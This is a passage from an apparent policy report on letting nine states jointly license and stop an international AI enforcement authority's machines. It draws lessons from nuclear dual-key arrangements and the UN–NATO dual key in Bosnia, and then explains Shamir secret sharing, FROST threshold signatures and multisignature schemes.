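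The value of delay is more doubtful. A permissive action link protects a weapon that normally sits in storage under guard, so a seizure is usually obvious and the owner can respond while the lock still holds. The director, however, would possess the authority's machines from the first day. His engineers would repair and update them every week, and an engineer could spend months weakening the signature check while appearing to do routine work. The states would gain time only if their own inspectors noticed the change.

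A nuclear lock also keeps a weapon idle for almost its entire life, whereas the authority's enforcement system would have to run all the time. Its lock would therefore need to open repeatedly, and each opening would give someone a chance to make a mistake or take a shortcut. Nuclear controls focus on the time before a president authorizes use, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that the danger of unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike. Repeated locking would have an advantage here, because an expiring license would restore the states' control at the end of every period without anyone having to collect the old codes.

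Nuclear practice offers much less guidance on stopping something that is already running. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch. PALs and key switches act before launch, so they are more like the license the authority would need to run than like a stop order.

Some features of nuclear locks would do harm if the states copied them directly. A weapon that disables itself after too many wrong codes is useless to a thief, but if the authority's machines did the same, a state could shut them down with false codes to escape enforcement. The machines would not need such a limit, because guessing a digital signature is practically impossible. Disabling a machine that someone has physically opened makes more sense, but the states would need enough spares to keep enforcement going.

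The nine states would also have to agree on who builds the lock. American officials considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan but decided that the law did not allow it. The Pakistanis, for their part, worried that the locks might contain a hidden kill switch that the United States could use. According to American officials, Pakistan developed its own version. Each of the nine states could similarly suspect a chip or signing device made by another member, but nine separate national designs would be hard to combine into one lock.

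## Military force under the keys of more than one government

Under a dual-key arrangement, two governments or organizations must each consent before anyone uses a weapon or a force. This differs from a Minuteman launch center, where two officers turn separate keys but answer to the same president.

Some joint controls require an action from each government before a weapon can be used, so a refusal physically prevents its use. Under others, one government can use the weapon alone and has only promised to consult the other or wait for its agreement. If it breaks that promise, the other government can complain, but usually only after the weapon has gone off.

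### Thor missiles in Britain

From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles from bases in eastern England. Each missile carried a 1.44-megaton warhead and could reach the Soviet Union. American law required the United States to keep control of the warheads. The British government also wanted some control, partly because the Labour opposition was attacking the government over American nuclear operations in the country. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) quotes a British request for wording that would "at least appear" to give Britain some physical control over further missiles on US bases.

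Britain had real control over the launch of Thor missiles. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the prime minister's order would reach the site through RAF Bomber Command, and the president's would come through an American air division as a separate coded message. Each government could therefore stop a launch by withholding its order.

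The Thor missiles' dual-key mechanism had faults. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to fix all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that looking for ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find its weaknesses. The Thors never had permissive action links.

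Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missile without American consent. They find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch. The two vetoes were formally equal, but Britain's was more secure because British personnel carried out the rest of the launch.

The warheads were originally going to stay in storage until a crisis, which would have been a further barrier. Preparing the missiles would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on where the warheads were. But British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, ready to launch in 15 minutes. A letter to the US secretary of state objected that the United States could hardly claim exclusive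 custody of a warhead when its only real control was one of the firing keys and the ally had a key too.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of Bomber Command brought 59 of the 60 missiles to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The American air division in Britain must have known, but there is no sign that senior officials in Washington did. The American officers, who normally kept their keys in a safe, wore them around their necks. The crisis showed that Britain could change the danger considerably without American consent, because the keys covered launching and arming but not readiness. It did not test whether one government could have stopped the other, because nobody ordered a launch.

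### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

The United States also stationed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. These had dual keys too, but they came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, rather than a separate joint-control agreement like Britain's. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Jeffrey Michaels's history of how NATO would have decided to use nuclear weapons, describes how Italy tried to extend its right of consent from the Jupiters to every nuclear weapon on its territory. American officials first offered a vague reference to NATO procedures, then gave in.

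At the height of the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers worried that someone might fire the Jupiter missiles in Turkey without authority. Kennedy then secretly promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to withdraw them. The British ambassador in Ankara had warned that the Turkish government would find such a trade "repugnant". Turkey's key allowed it to refuse a launch, but gave it no say in whether the United States, which owned the missiles, traded them away.

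The nine states could make the same mistake if their keys covered only certain uses of the authority's machines. The director could still move the machines, lend them to a friendly government or prepare them for a new purpose without asking for signatures until the end.

### What a promise to consult is worth

Most of NATO's nuclear arrangements promised allies consultation but did not give them a key. In May 1962 the allies agreed on the Athens Guidelines, which made consultation depend on the kind of attack. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, there would be very little chance to consult. The allies expected to consult after a large conventional attack, but they agreed that consultation was required before using nuclear weapons only in response to smaller or more ambiguous attacks.

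Consultation did not always give a government the right to refuse. From 1971 the British prime minister had to "consult directly with" the West German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but did not need the chancellor's agreement. During the Cuban missile crisis the British chiefs of staff understood that Washington would notify them before taking decisive action, but that the notice "might take the form of information rather than consultation".

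In 1983 British ministers considered asking for a dual key on the American cruise missiles about to arrive in Britain. They decided against it because asking would imply they had lost confidence in the United States, and because Italy would then want one too. They still had some leverage, since the missiles were meant to leave their bases before firing and would need the national authorities' help to leave. A US Senate report called this "an effective potential veto". But the missiles could technically be fired from inside the bases, so the veto would have been weakest against an American government determined to act alone.

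The British ministers' embarrassment is a good reason to settle the question of a physical veto early. The nine states could demand one as a routine condition of founding the authority. Once it was running, the same demand would look like an accusation against the director, and some governments would probably prefer not to make it.

### The Multilateral Force and the missing voting rule

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, European governments began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them once Soviet missiles could hit American cities. One proposed answer was the Multilateral Force, a nuclear force that NATO members would own and operate together. From 1963, Washington promoted a version with 25 surface ships, each carrying Polaris missiles and a crew drawn from several countries.

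The planners had to decide who could order the fleet to fire. If all fifteen NATO members had to agree, any one of them could prevent a launch, and an enemy might conclude that the force would never fire. If a majority was enough, a country could be drawn into a nuclear war it had voted against. An American veto would avoid both problems, but the Europeans would still depend on the United States to make the decision, and they had stopped trusting it to do so.

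Several people tried to find a compromise:

- In 1962 NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, suggested either weighted votes or a decision by a small group of members. The United States rejected both.
- In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that all fifteen members decide by consensus in peacetime and that five of them decide by majority in wartime. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the United States and Britain, which Michaels calls scarcely credible.
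- General Lauris Norstad, who had just retired as NATO's supreme commander, proposed majority voting among the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and perhaps two rotating members. A country that lost the vote could withhold any nuclear forces it had not already committed to NATO.

Norstad's rule would have been easier for the nuclear powers to accept because they would have lost less if outvoted. But that also meant the majority controlled less.

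The Europeans wanted to be able to stop the Americans from starting a nuclear war in Europe, but they did not want anyone, including the Americans, to be able to stop a nuclear defense of Europe. In the mid-1950s some Danish officials did not want a vote on using nuclear weapons, because they expected that voters who knew Denmark had influence would press it to oppose any use. West Germany wanted to be consulted about weapons on its soil but feared that a slow decision would mean the destruction of its interior, so it saw advantages in leaving the final decision to Washington.

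Michaels argues that the allies deliberately kept their procedures vague because writing them down would have exposed these divisions. By the mid-1960s they had given up on sharing weapons. In December 1966 they created the Nuclear Planning Group, which discussed policy in peacetime and had no substantive role in a wartime decision. An American destroyer had meanwhile sailed with sailors from several countries, so the planners knew that such a crew could run a warship, but the sailors' governments still had no agreed way to decide when to fire.

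The nine states could not leave this open for as long as NATO did, because their machines would have to check for an exact number of signatures. They could still be vague about the circumstances in which each government would sign. That might help them agree on a treaty, but they would have the same argument later, when a license was about to expire.

### The Soviet arsenal after December 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, its long-range nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The four countries and other former Soviet republics signed an agreement on these weapons in Minsk on December 30, 1991. Until the weapons were eliminated, the Russian president was to decide on their use "in agreement with" the leaders of the other three nuclear states. He was also to consult the other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that had replaced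 the union.

As a voting rule, this required unanimity among four leaders. But five days earlier Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet president, had handed control of the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. The command system ran from Moscow and needed no code from the other three capitals, so Yeltsin could have launched the missiles without their leaders' consent, although doing so would have broken the Minsk agreement.

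Ukraine's leaders saw the weakness of this arrangement. In 1992 they claimed administrative control over the nuclear forces on their soil, which covered matters such as personnel and supplies. They also sought a technical way to block a launch from Ukrainian territory, but it is unclear whether they ever had one that would have worked.

A blocking device was a much more modest aim for Ukraine than launch control, which would have required defeating Russia's electronic locks. Ukraine only had to break one necessary link to block a launch, and its physical possession of the missile sites would have helped. However, Moscow could have seen an attempt to install such a device as the start of an attempt to take over the weapons.

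The institutions around the promise were also short-lived. In June 1993 the Commonwealth abolished its joint military command, and Russia's defense ministry took over its role in nuclear control. By the end of 1996 the other three states had sent all their warheads to Russia. Nobody tried to use the weapons in the meantime, so there is no evidence of how Yeltsin would have treated a refusal.

### The UN–NATO dual key in Bosnia

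In 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas". A UN peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, had a mandate to deter attacks on them, but it relied on NATO for aircraft.

The UN's *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) describes the dual key that the UN and NATO agreed on in August 1993. The UN secretary-general would authorize the first use of air power. Air strikes would also require both the UN force commander and NATO's commander in southern Europe to agree, each with authority from his own organization. The UN distinguished these strikes from close air support, which protected peacekeepers under attack and needed approval from the secretary-general's special representative, Yasushi Akashi.

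The two keys were physically unequal because NATO had the aircraft and the bombs. No aircraft flew if NATO refused, but a UN refusal stopped NATO only as long as NATO kept to its agreement with the UN.

The organizations soon disagreed about the purpose of the arrangement. NATO wanted to use the threat of bombing to make the Bosnian Serbs lift the siege of Sarajevo. UN officials worried that Serb forces would retaliate against peacekeepers. The threat had some effect. In February 1994, after a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, NATO set a deadline for both sides to withdraw their heavy weapons or put them under UN control. Both sides complied for many of their weapons.

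The first request for close air support came on March 12, 1994, when a Serb tank was firing near French peacekeepers at Bihac. The approval process took so long that no support arrived.

In April, Serb forces attacked Gorazde, another safe area. The UN called in NATO aircraft on two successive days, and each time the shelling stopped. Serb troops then took about 150 UN personnel hostage. Two days later, a NATO aircraft flew over a tank several times because the UN wanted confirmation that the tank was attacking, and Serb troops shot the aircraft down. After that, NATO's commander said he would no longer approve attacks on tactical targets, only on strategic ones. Over the two years both organizations used their vetoes, the UN mainly to protect its soldiers and NATO, on this occasion, to protect its pilots.

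### The refusals before Srebrenica fell

Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica on July 6, 1995. FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone* records how one request for air support from the Dutch peacekeepers had to go from their battalion commander through UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo to Zagreb. Officers in Sarajevo turned down the requests the battalion made from July 6 to 8, so the people in Zagreb who held the UN's key never considered them. Nobody mentioned the attack when the secretary-general met his senior commanders in Geneva on July 8.

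On July 9 the UN ordered the Dutch to block the roads into the town and warned the Serbs that an attack on the Dutch position would bring close air support. NATO promised to have aircraft available from six the next morning. On July 10 Serb forces shelled the town and fired on a Dutch vehicle, but the UN put off using the aircraft.

Bad information made the decision harder. The Dutch at first thought that Bosniaks, the people they were there to protect, had attacked one of their vehicles. They corrected the report within hours, but the earlier version had already gone up the chain of command, and an official repeated it to the Security Council. He also did not mention the refusals of July 6 to 8, which apparently nobody in the UN Secretariat knew about.

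Srebrenica fell on July 11, after a morning of confusion over air support. NATO aircraft attacked that day, but the Dutch defense minister called for a halt because the bombing endangered his troops. Akashi suspended the strikes, saying the troops' safety was paramount (Reuters, 1995). Over the following days, Serb forces murdered thousands of Bosniak men and boys.

According to the United Nations, Serb documents suggest that the attackers at first had limited aims and decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing with unexpected ease. If so, the early refusals may have mattered more than the later ones.

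### Paralysis or disagreement?

Many of those involved blamed the dual key. Participants in a 2015 conference in The Hague agreed that the "cumbersome" system had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's conference report (2015). Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defense minister in 1995, said there that air power could have deterred attacks on the safe areas, but that nobody had systematically threatened to use it before that August. The lost requests support the criticism of the dual key, since a battalion under attack had to persuade several headquarters, and any of them could drop the request without telling the one above.

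The other explanation is that the governments behind the two keys disagreed about using force, and the dual key let those opposed block it. UN officials estimated in 1993 that protecting the safe areas would take about 32,000 more troops. The countries that sponsored the plan preferred a much smaller force, and none of them initially offered soldiers. The Security Council approved 7,600 troops, of whom fewer than 3,000 had arrived nearly seven months later. Sweden would not let its troops go to Srebrenica.

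Governments with soldiers in Bosnia had reason to fear bombing. In 1994 the British general commanding the UN troops there lobbied his government against wider air strikes. Three days before Srebrenica fell, the UN force commander described the peacekeepers in the enclaves as 900 potential hostages. The United States, which favored a harder line, had no combat troops among the peacekeepers. But according to the National Security Archive, General Rupert Smith, who commanded the UN troops in Bosnia in 1995, also argued for more aggressive action, to break the cycle of escalation and retreat in which the Serbs took hostages to prevent air strikes.

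These objections would have remained even if the UN had held no key. Britain, France and the Netherlands also belonged to NATO and could have resisted the bombing in its council, which decides by consensus.

Later events offer a partial test. After an international meeting in London on July 21, the secretary-general transferred the UN's key for air strikes to the force commander, General Bernard Janvier. On August 28 shells killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market. Smith, acting for Janvier, turned the UN's key, and NATO began a large bombing campaign on August 30.

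The shorter chain clearly helped, but the governments had also agreed in London on a stronger response, and British peacekeepers had left Gorazde, where Serb forces could have seized them. Akashi had delegated his authority over close air support to the force commander on July 9, but the aircraft did not attack the next day. The disagreement among governments therefore seems the more important cause. The long chain of approval made it worse, because officials could refuse a request without any government having to defend the refusal.

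### What a refusal could do

| Case | Who held the keys | Effect of a refusal | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | Britain and the United States | physically prevented launch or arming, apart from faults in the mechanism | alert in the Cuban crisis, but no launch order | Britain raised readiness alone; the missiles left in 1963 |
| Jupiter | the United States and the host, Italy or Turkey | physically prevented launch | the same crisis | Washington secretly traded the missiles away |
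| Multilateral Force | never settled; proposals ranged from a small group to all fifteen members | never settled | none | NATO dropped the plan |
| Soviet arsenal | four leaders on paper, but Moscow had the codes | broke an agreement without preventing launch | none | the warheads went to Russia |
| Bosnia | the UN and NATO | NATO's refusal kept aircraft away; the UN's bound NATO only politically | Gorazde, Srebrenica and Sarajevo | refusals and delays, then a bombing campaign |

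A political veto can be strong. NATO respected the UN's key in Bosnia for two years, largely because several NATO members had soldiers at risk. The authority's director might have no such reason to keep a promise to the nine states.

Bosnia is also the closest of these cases to an international body enforcing rules, and it suggests how a violator might resist. The Serbs could prevent NATO air strikes without defeating its aircraft if they frightened the governments whose consent the strikes required. A state caught training a forbidden model could similarly threaten the companies, citizens or power supplies of a few key holders. If enforcement required six signatures, the state would have to frighten four governments rather than one, but those four might well be its neighbors.

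The lost requests are another reason to prefer an expiring license to a stop order. Officials could prevent a stop order by delaying or suppressing a report that the authority was misbehaving, as officers in Sarajevo did with the Dutch requests. If they suppressed a renewal request, the license would expire and the director's own machines would lose their permission to run.

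## Secret sharing and threshold signatures

Unlike the UN's veto in Bosnia, a cryptographic threshold doesn't depend on anyone keeping an agreement. If a license needs the joint signature of six states, five states that break the treaty still cannot compute a valid signature.

### A secret hidden in a curve

Shamir started from a puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. Each group of five must be shut out by a different lock, and there are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Under a six-of-nine rule, the nine states would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. Both numbers grow exponentially with the size of the group.

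Shamir's scheme uses points on a curve instead of locks. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general m points fix a polynomial of degree m − 1. The secret is the polynomial's constant term, which is its value at x = 0, and the other coefficients are random. Each holder's share is the value at a different x. Any m holders can work out the polynomial from their shares and find the secret. For the nine states, the polynomial would have degree five and each state would hold one of nine points.

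All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so only the remainder after dividing by that prime counts. Take five holders, any three of whom should be able to recover the secret. Let the prime be 17, the secret 13 and the random coefficients 10 and 2:

f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x²

| Holder | f(x) | Share (remainder modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 113 | 11 |

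Holders 1, 3 and 5 can recover the secret by interpolation, which means multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can compute them:

- Holder 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1) × 5/(5 − 1) = 15/8. Modulo 17 this is 4, because 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 15.
- Holder 3's weight is 1/(1 − 3) × 5/(5 − 3) = −5/4, which is 3, because −4 × 3 = −12, and that equals 5 modulo 17.
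- Holder 5's weight is 1/(1 − 5) × 3/(3 − 5) = 3/8, which is 11, because 8 × 11 = 88, which leaves a remainder of 3.

The sum is 4 × 8 + 3 × 10 + 11 × 11 = 183, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. Any other three holders would also get 13. For example, holders 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 3, −3 and 1, so their sum is 24 − 21 + 10 = 13.

Now suppose that holders 1 and 3 try to find the secret without anyone else. Their two weighted shares add up to 62, or 11 modulo 17. If y is holder 5's share, the secret is 11 + 11y. They don't know y, and each possible value of y leads to a different secret:

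| If holder 5's share were... | the secret would be... |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 11 | 13 |
| 16 | 0 |

The other twelve values of y give the other twelve possible secrets. Because the coefficients were random, all seventeen secrets are equally likely, so holders 1 and 3 know no more than an outsider, however much computing power they have. They could still guess correctly with a chance of one in seventeen, but a real signing key has more than 2²⁵² possible values.

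The basic scheme does not protect the holders from a false share. If holder 5 claims that its share is 12, the three holders recover 7 instead of 13, and they cannot tell from the calculation that the result is wrong.

### The danger of putting the key back together

Secret sharing works well for a secret that its holders need only once, such as the combination of a safe, but the nine states would need their signing key every time they renewed a license.

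Shamir's example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and a signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. He pointed out that the device contains no secret between uses, so nobody has to guard it against inspection. The company still has to guard it against tampering, because anyone who alters the device so that it keeps the key can sign checks alone from then on.

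If the nine states rebuilt their key this way every three months, whoever ran the device would have four chances a year to copy the key. With a copy, the director could license his own machines indefinitely, and the states would still have all nine shares in their vaults and no obvious reason to worry.

### How a threshold signature avoids this

In a threshold signature scheme, each holder uses its share to compute part of a signature, and someone adds the parts together without rebuilding the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such scheme. The Internet Research Task Force published it as RFC 9591, an informational document rather than a standard.

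FROST starts from a key that is already in Shamir shares. The states could get those shares from a trusted dealer or create them jointly, which is a matter of key generation. A coordinator then runs the signing:

1. **Commitment.** Each signer picks two random secret numbers, called nonces, for this signature only. It publishes a commitment to each nonce, which is a value that anyone can compute from the nonce but that nobody can feasibly turn back into it.
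2. **Partial signatures.** The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. From these and the joint public key, each signer computes a number called the challenge. Its partial signature is its nonces plus the product of the challenge, its interpolation weight and its share.
3. **Combination.** The coordinator adds up the partial signatures. The total, together with the combined commitment, is the finished signature.

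Each signer multiplies its second nonce by a factor computed from the message and everyone's commitments, then adds the result to its first nonce. This ties the partial signature to one message and one group of signers, and prevents a forgery attack that worked against earlier schemes of this type.

The numbers from the 3-of-5 example show why the parts add up. For brevity, each holder uses one nonce and the challenge is 2. Holders 1, 3 and 5 pick the nonces 5, 6 and 1.

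| Holder | Weight × share | Times the challenge | Plus the nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

All the entries are modulo 17. The partial signatures 1, 15 and 5 add up to 21, which is 4 modulo 17. A single person who had the whole key, 13, and used the nonce 12 (5 + 6 + 1) would compute 12 + 2 × 13 = 38, which is also 4 modulo 17. The result is an ordinary signature under the key 13, although nobody ever computed 13.

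The nonce hides the share in a partial signature. If its nonce is unknown, holder 1's partial signature of 1 is consistent with any share. But the nonce protects the share only if it is used once. Suppose holder 1 uses the nonce 5 again when the challenge is 3. Its partial signature is then 5 + 3 × 15 = 50, or 16. Anyone who has seen both partial signatures can subtract 1 from 16 to get 15, divide by the weight of 4, and learn that the share is 8. Real FROST uses two nonces, which complicates the calculation, but Connolly and colleagues warn that reuse can still expose the entire key. A faulty random number generator could therefore expose a government's share without anyone entering its vault.

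The coordinator never sees a share. Even a corrupt coordinator working with m − 1 signers cannot forge a signature. But it can prevent one by losing messages or never starting the process, so the nine states should not let the director coordinate a stop order. They could also send their commitments and partial signatures directly to each other, without a coordinator.

Any signer can spoil a round of FROST by sending a bad partial signature or none at all. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad one by checking each partial signature against a public value for that signer's share, and then start again with a different group. A wrapper protocol called ROAST keeps signing going despite such behavior. A spoiled round would be a nuisance with a three-month license but might stop the machines with a one-minute license.

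### Quantum computers and the search for replacements

FROST's security relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a large enough quantum computer could solve. An attacker with such a machine wouldn't need any state's share, because he could compute the joint private key from the public key, which every licensed chip would contain. Shamir's secret sharing does not have this weakness, because its security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

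The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to disallow its current quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035, according to *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). It might still allow them in hybrid schemes, where an added quantum-resistant signature keeps the combination secure. A US executive order of June 2026 sets an earlier deadline, the end of 2031, for the most important federal systems.

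NIST has standardized quantum-resistant signatures for single signers. ML-DSA is based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA is based on hash functions, which scramble data into a short fingerprint. Both are harder to divide among several signers than the signatures FROST produces. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, cites a proof that for hash-based signatures, the signers would have to compute the hash function jointly, which would be impractical. Threshold versions of the lattice signatures exist, but she describes them as research that institutions do not yet rely on in production.

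Brandão and Peralta's call invites teams to submit threshold schemes for public study. By mid-October 2026, NIST had held three rounds of preview talks, covering 60 short written plans. They included FROST, three designs for threshold ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), one for Falcon (another lattice signature), and a few based on hash functions. Full submissions must include a specification, working code and performance tests. The original deadline was October 19, but NIST later said it would confirm the dates only after the third round of talks.

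NIST expects to publish a first report around 2027. The report may lead to further work or recommendations, but NIST doesn't promise a standard in its call. If the nine states waited for one, they would still have to put some public key into their chips in the meantime, and chips can stay in use for years.

### Counting signatures instead

Instead of using threshold signatures, each state could have its own ordinary signing key. The machines could store all nine public keys and accept a license only if it had valid signatures from at least six states. Cryptographers call this multisignature, or multisig.

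A signature list is easier to build than a FROST signature because the states can use standard signing hardware and don't need to create a joint key. It can also resist quantum computers now, since each state can sign with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. The list gives the machines a record of which states signed, which they can't get from a FROST signature because it looks like one person's signature.

A license with six separate valid signatures proves that someone used six states' keys, whereas a valid FROST signature proves only that someone used the joint key. A dishonest dealer who kept a copy of the joint key when creating the shares could produce a valid FROST signature alone, and a chip could not detect this.

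The disadvantage of a list is that recovering from a theft is harder. A thief with six states' signing keys can issue licenses, just as a thief with six FROST shares can. But holders of secret shares can replace all of them without changing the joint key, which makes a few stolen shares useless. With a list, a stolen key remains usable until the machines get a new public key for that state, which could take a while if they include thousands of chips in private buildings.

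Porechna's July 2026 proposal combines the two approaches. She works for EternaX Labs and designed it for companies that hold digital assets for others, but the states could use it to approve licenses. A license would have to pass two checks. The first counts ordinary signatures. The second requires a number that she calls a seal, which the approving members compute from Shamir shares.

The seal is k₁x + k₂, where x is a number derived from the order and k₁ and k₂ are secrets. No member knows either secret, but every member has a share of each. To approve an order, a member computes k₁x + k₂ with its own shares in place of k₁ and k₂, and signs the result. The member also reveals the two shares so that the machine can check them against commitments recorded in advance. With enough correct results, the machine can interpolate the seal. The members must use each pair of secrets only once, so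 they prepare a large batch of pairs beforehand.

A thief who stole six signing keys would pass the first gate but not the second, because he would lack the shares. But if the six states had already approved an order with a pair of secrets that the machine had not yet marked as used, their shares for that pair would be public. The thief could then attach those shares to his own order and sign it.

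| | FROST | Signature list | Porechna's two gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine checks | one signature | at least six signatures | at least six signatures and a seal |
| A thief needs | six shares | six signing keys | six signing keys and, normally, six sets of unused shares |
| The machine learns who signed | no | yes | yes |
| Resists quantum computers | no | yes, with the right signatures | yes, with the right signatures |
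| Extra work | two rounds of messages | more signatures to store and check | special checking software and a record of used secrets |

Preparing the secrets does not require members to send much data. Porechna estimates that with 20 members and a batch of 10,000 pairs, each member would send about 12 megabytes. Such a batch would last the nine states more than a century if they renewed a license weekly, but only seven days if they renewed it every minute.

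Keeping track of used secrets is the larger problem. Every machine that accepts orders must share one up-to-date record of them, which would be manageable in a few of the authority's data centers but hard for chips scattered around the world. The proposal is also very new, and its published demonstration covers groups of three and five members.

A signature list is probably the better choice for the authority's own machines, which can easily store nine public keys. A threshold signature would be more useful if the states needed a single small check that fits hardware already in use.

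### When some states count for more

So far every state has had one share, but powerful members would probably ask for more. Shamir showed how to allow this with the example of a company in which the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. With a threshold of three, the president can sign a check alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and any three other executives can sign together.

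Suppose that states A and B get three shares each and the other seven states get one each, for a total of thirteen, and that renewing a license takes eight. A and B can renew it with any two of the others. If A and B both refuse, the other seven states cannot renew it because they hold only seven shares, but neither A nor B can block renewal alone.

Weights also make A's vault a better target for theft. A burglar who broke into it would get three of the eight shares he needs, but he would get only one from a smaller state's vault. The states could require A to store its shares in three places, but A's government would still control them all.

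Some rules cannot be expressed as weights. Suppose the nine states fall into three regions (A to C, D to F and G to I), and a license needs at least two states from each. Then ABDEGH and ACDFGH should pass, but ABCDGH should fail because D is the only signer from its region, and ADEFGH should fail because A is. Each state appears as many times in the two groups that should pass as in the two that should fail, so both pairs have the same total weight, whatever weight each state has. If both passing groups reach the threshold, at least one of the failing groups must reach it as well.

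In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on rules that cannot be expressed by giving holders different weights. His compartmented schemes divide the holders into groups and require enough consent within each of several groups, so extra signers in one group cannot make up for missing signers in another.

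*Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes how to build such a scheme using Shamir's method twice. The first step splits the secret into one share per group, and the second splits each group's share among its members. To recover the secret, enough members of a group rebuild that group's share, and enough groups combine theirs.

Each of the nine states could divide its share among three national bodies, such as the foreign ministry, the legislature and a court, and require two of them to agree before the share is used. No minister could then use the country's share alone after taking a bribe, or block its use by refusing to sign. A signature would still require six of the nine national shares.

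Under this rule, a license needs the agreement of at least twelve of the 27 national bodies, but it can fail even with nineteen in favor if those are all three bodies in five states and one body in each of the other four. Eight bodies can block a license if they sit in pairs in four states.

If the groups were the three regions and renewing the license required signatures from two states in each, any two states in the same region could stop the machines by refusing to sign. Under the plain six-of-nine rule, it takes four states. Under the regional rule, only 27 of the 84 possible combinations of six states could renew the license.

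A milder rule sets both an overall threshold and a minimum for each group. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) gives the example of requiring at least one participant from each group and four in total. If the nine states required at least one signer from every region and six in total, 81 of the 84 groups of six would qualify. A region could block renewal by itself only if all three of its members refused.

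Group rules treat the members of a group as interchangeable. *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* defines a family of schemes by this property, including weighted and compartmented ones. A state that considers itself more important than its neighbors might not accept such a rule and would probably ask for its own group.

The more complicated schemes have also been less secure. *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes* (2026) examined a family of compartmented schemes and found that the group thresholds had no effect, so any set of holders that reached the overall threshold could recover the secret, even if all of them came from the same group. If a group had at least as many members as the overall threshold, its members could recover the secret by meeting only the group's own, smaller threshold. Such a scheme would not have protected a regional veto.

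Using Shamir's method twice is safer because its security is well understood, but someone must then put the secret back together. FROST, as Connolly and colleagues specify it, has one threshold and does not divide signers into groups. With a signature list, the machines can enforce almost any rule, because each signature identifies its signer and the machines can count signatures by region or add up weights. The rule would then be a few lines of software, which the states would have to protect from whoever updates it.

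### What a valid signature proves

FROST guarantees that at least m holders are needed to produce a valid signature. According to Connolly and colleagues, this guarantee holds only if the shares were created and distributed securely, an attacker controls fewer than m of them, and the discrete logarithm problem remains hard.

This guarantee covers only the "never" half of the always/never problem. Six governments that want to sign will succeed only if their devices work, their messages arrive and all six complete the protocol.

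The guarantee also covers only the number of shares used, not whether their holders decided independently. Porechna acknowledges that bribing or coercing enough members defeats her design, with either a signature list or a threshold signature. If State A can tell five other governments what to do, it controls the key under a six-of-nine threshold. The resulting signature would be identical to one from six governments that had each made their own decision. Working out afterwards who misused a share is a separate problem, which FROST makes harder by hiding the signers.

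A signature also does not show that the signers understood what they were approving. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message to avoid becoming "signing oracles" that sign whatever they receive. Software can check that a payment transaction is in the right format and that the signers intended it. It can also check the site and expiry date on a license, but not whether the director has been bullying State F since the last renewal.

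The cryptography only lets the machine check whether a signature is valid. Other software must then let the chips run or stop them based on the result. Porechna's security analysis assumes that the machine performs its checks correctly, and she notes that every other design needs the same assumption.

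## Creating, storing and replacing key shares

A threshold signature protects the nine states only if nobody copied the key when it was created, and only while the right governments still hold the shares. If the authority lasted for decades, ministers would change many times, the hardware would be replaced several times, and the authority might lose some member states.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

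The simplest method uses a trusted dealer, who generates the key, splits it into shares, hands them out and deletes the original. However, nobody can prove that the dealer has deleted every copy. Witnesses from all nine states could watch the dealer's computer generate and split the key, then crush the computer, but they would still have to trust whoever built it.

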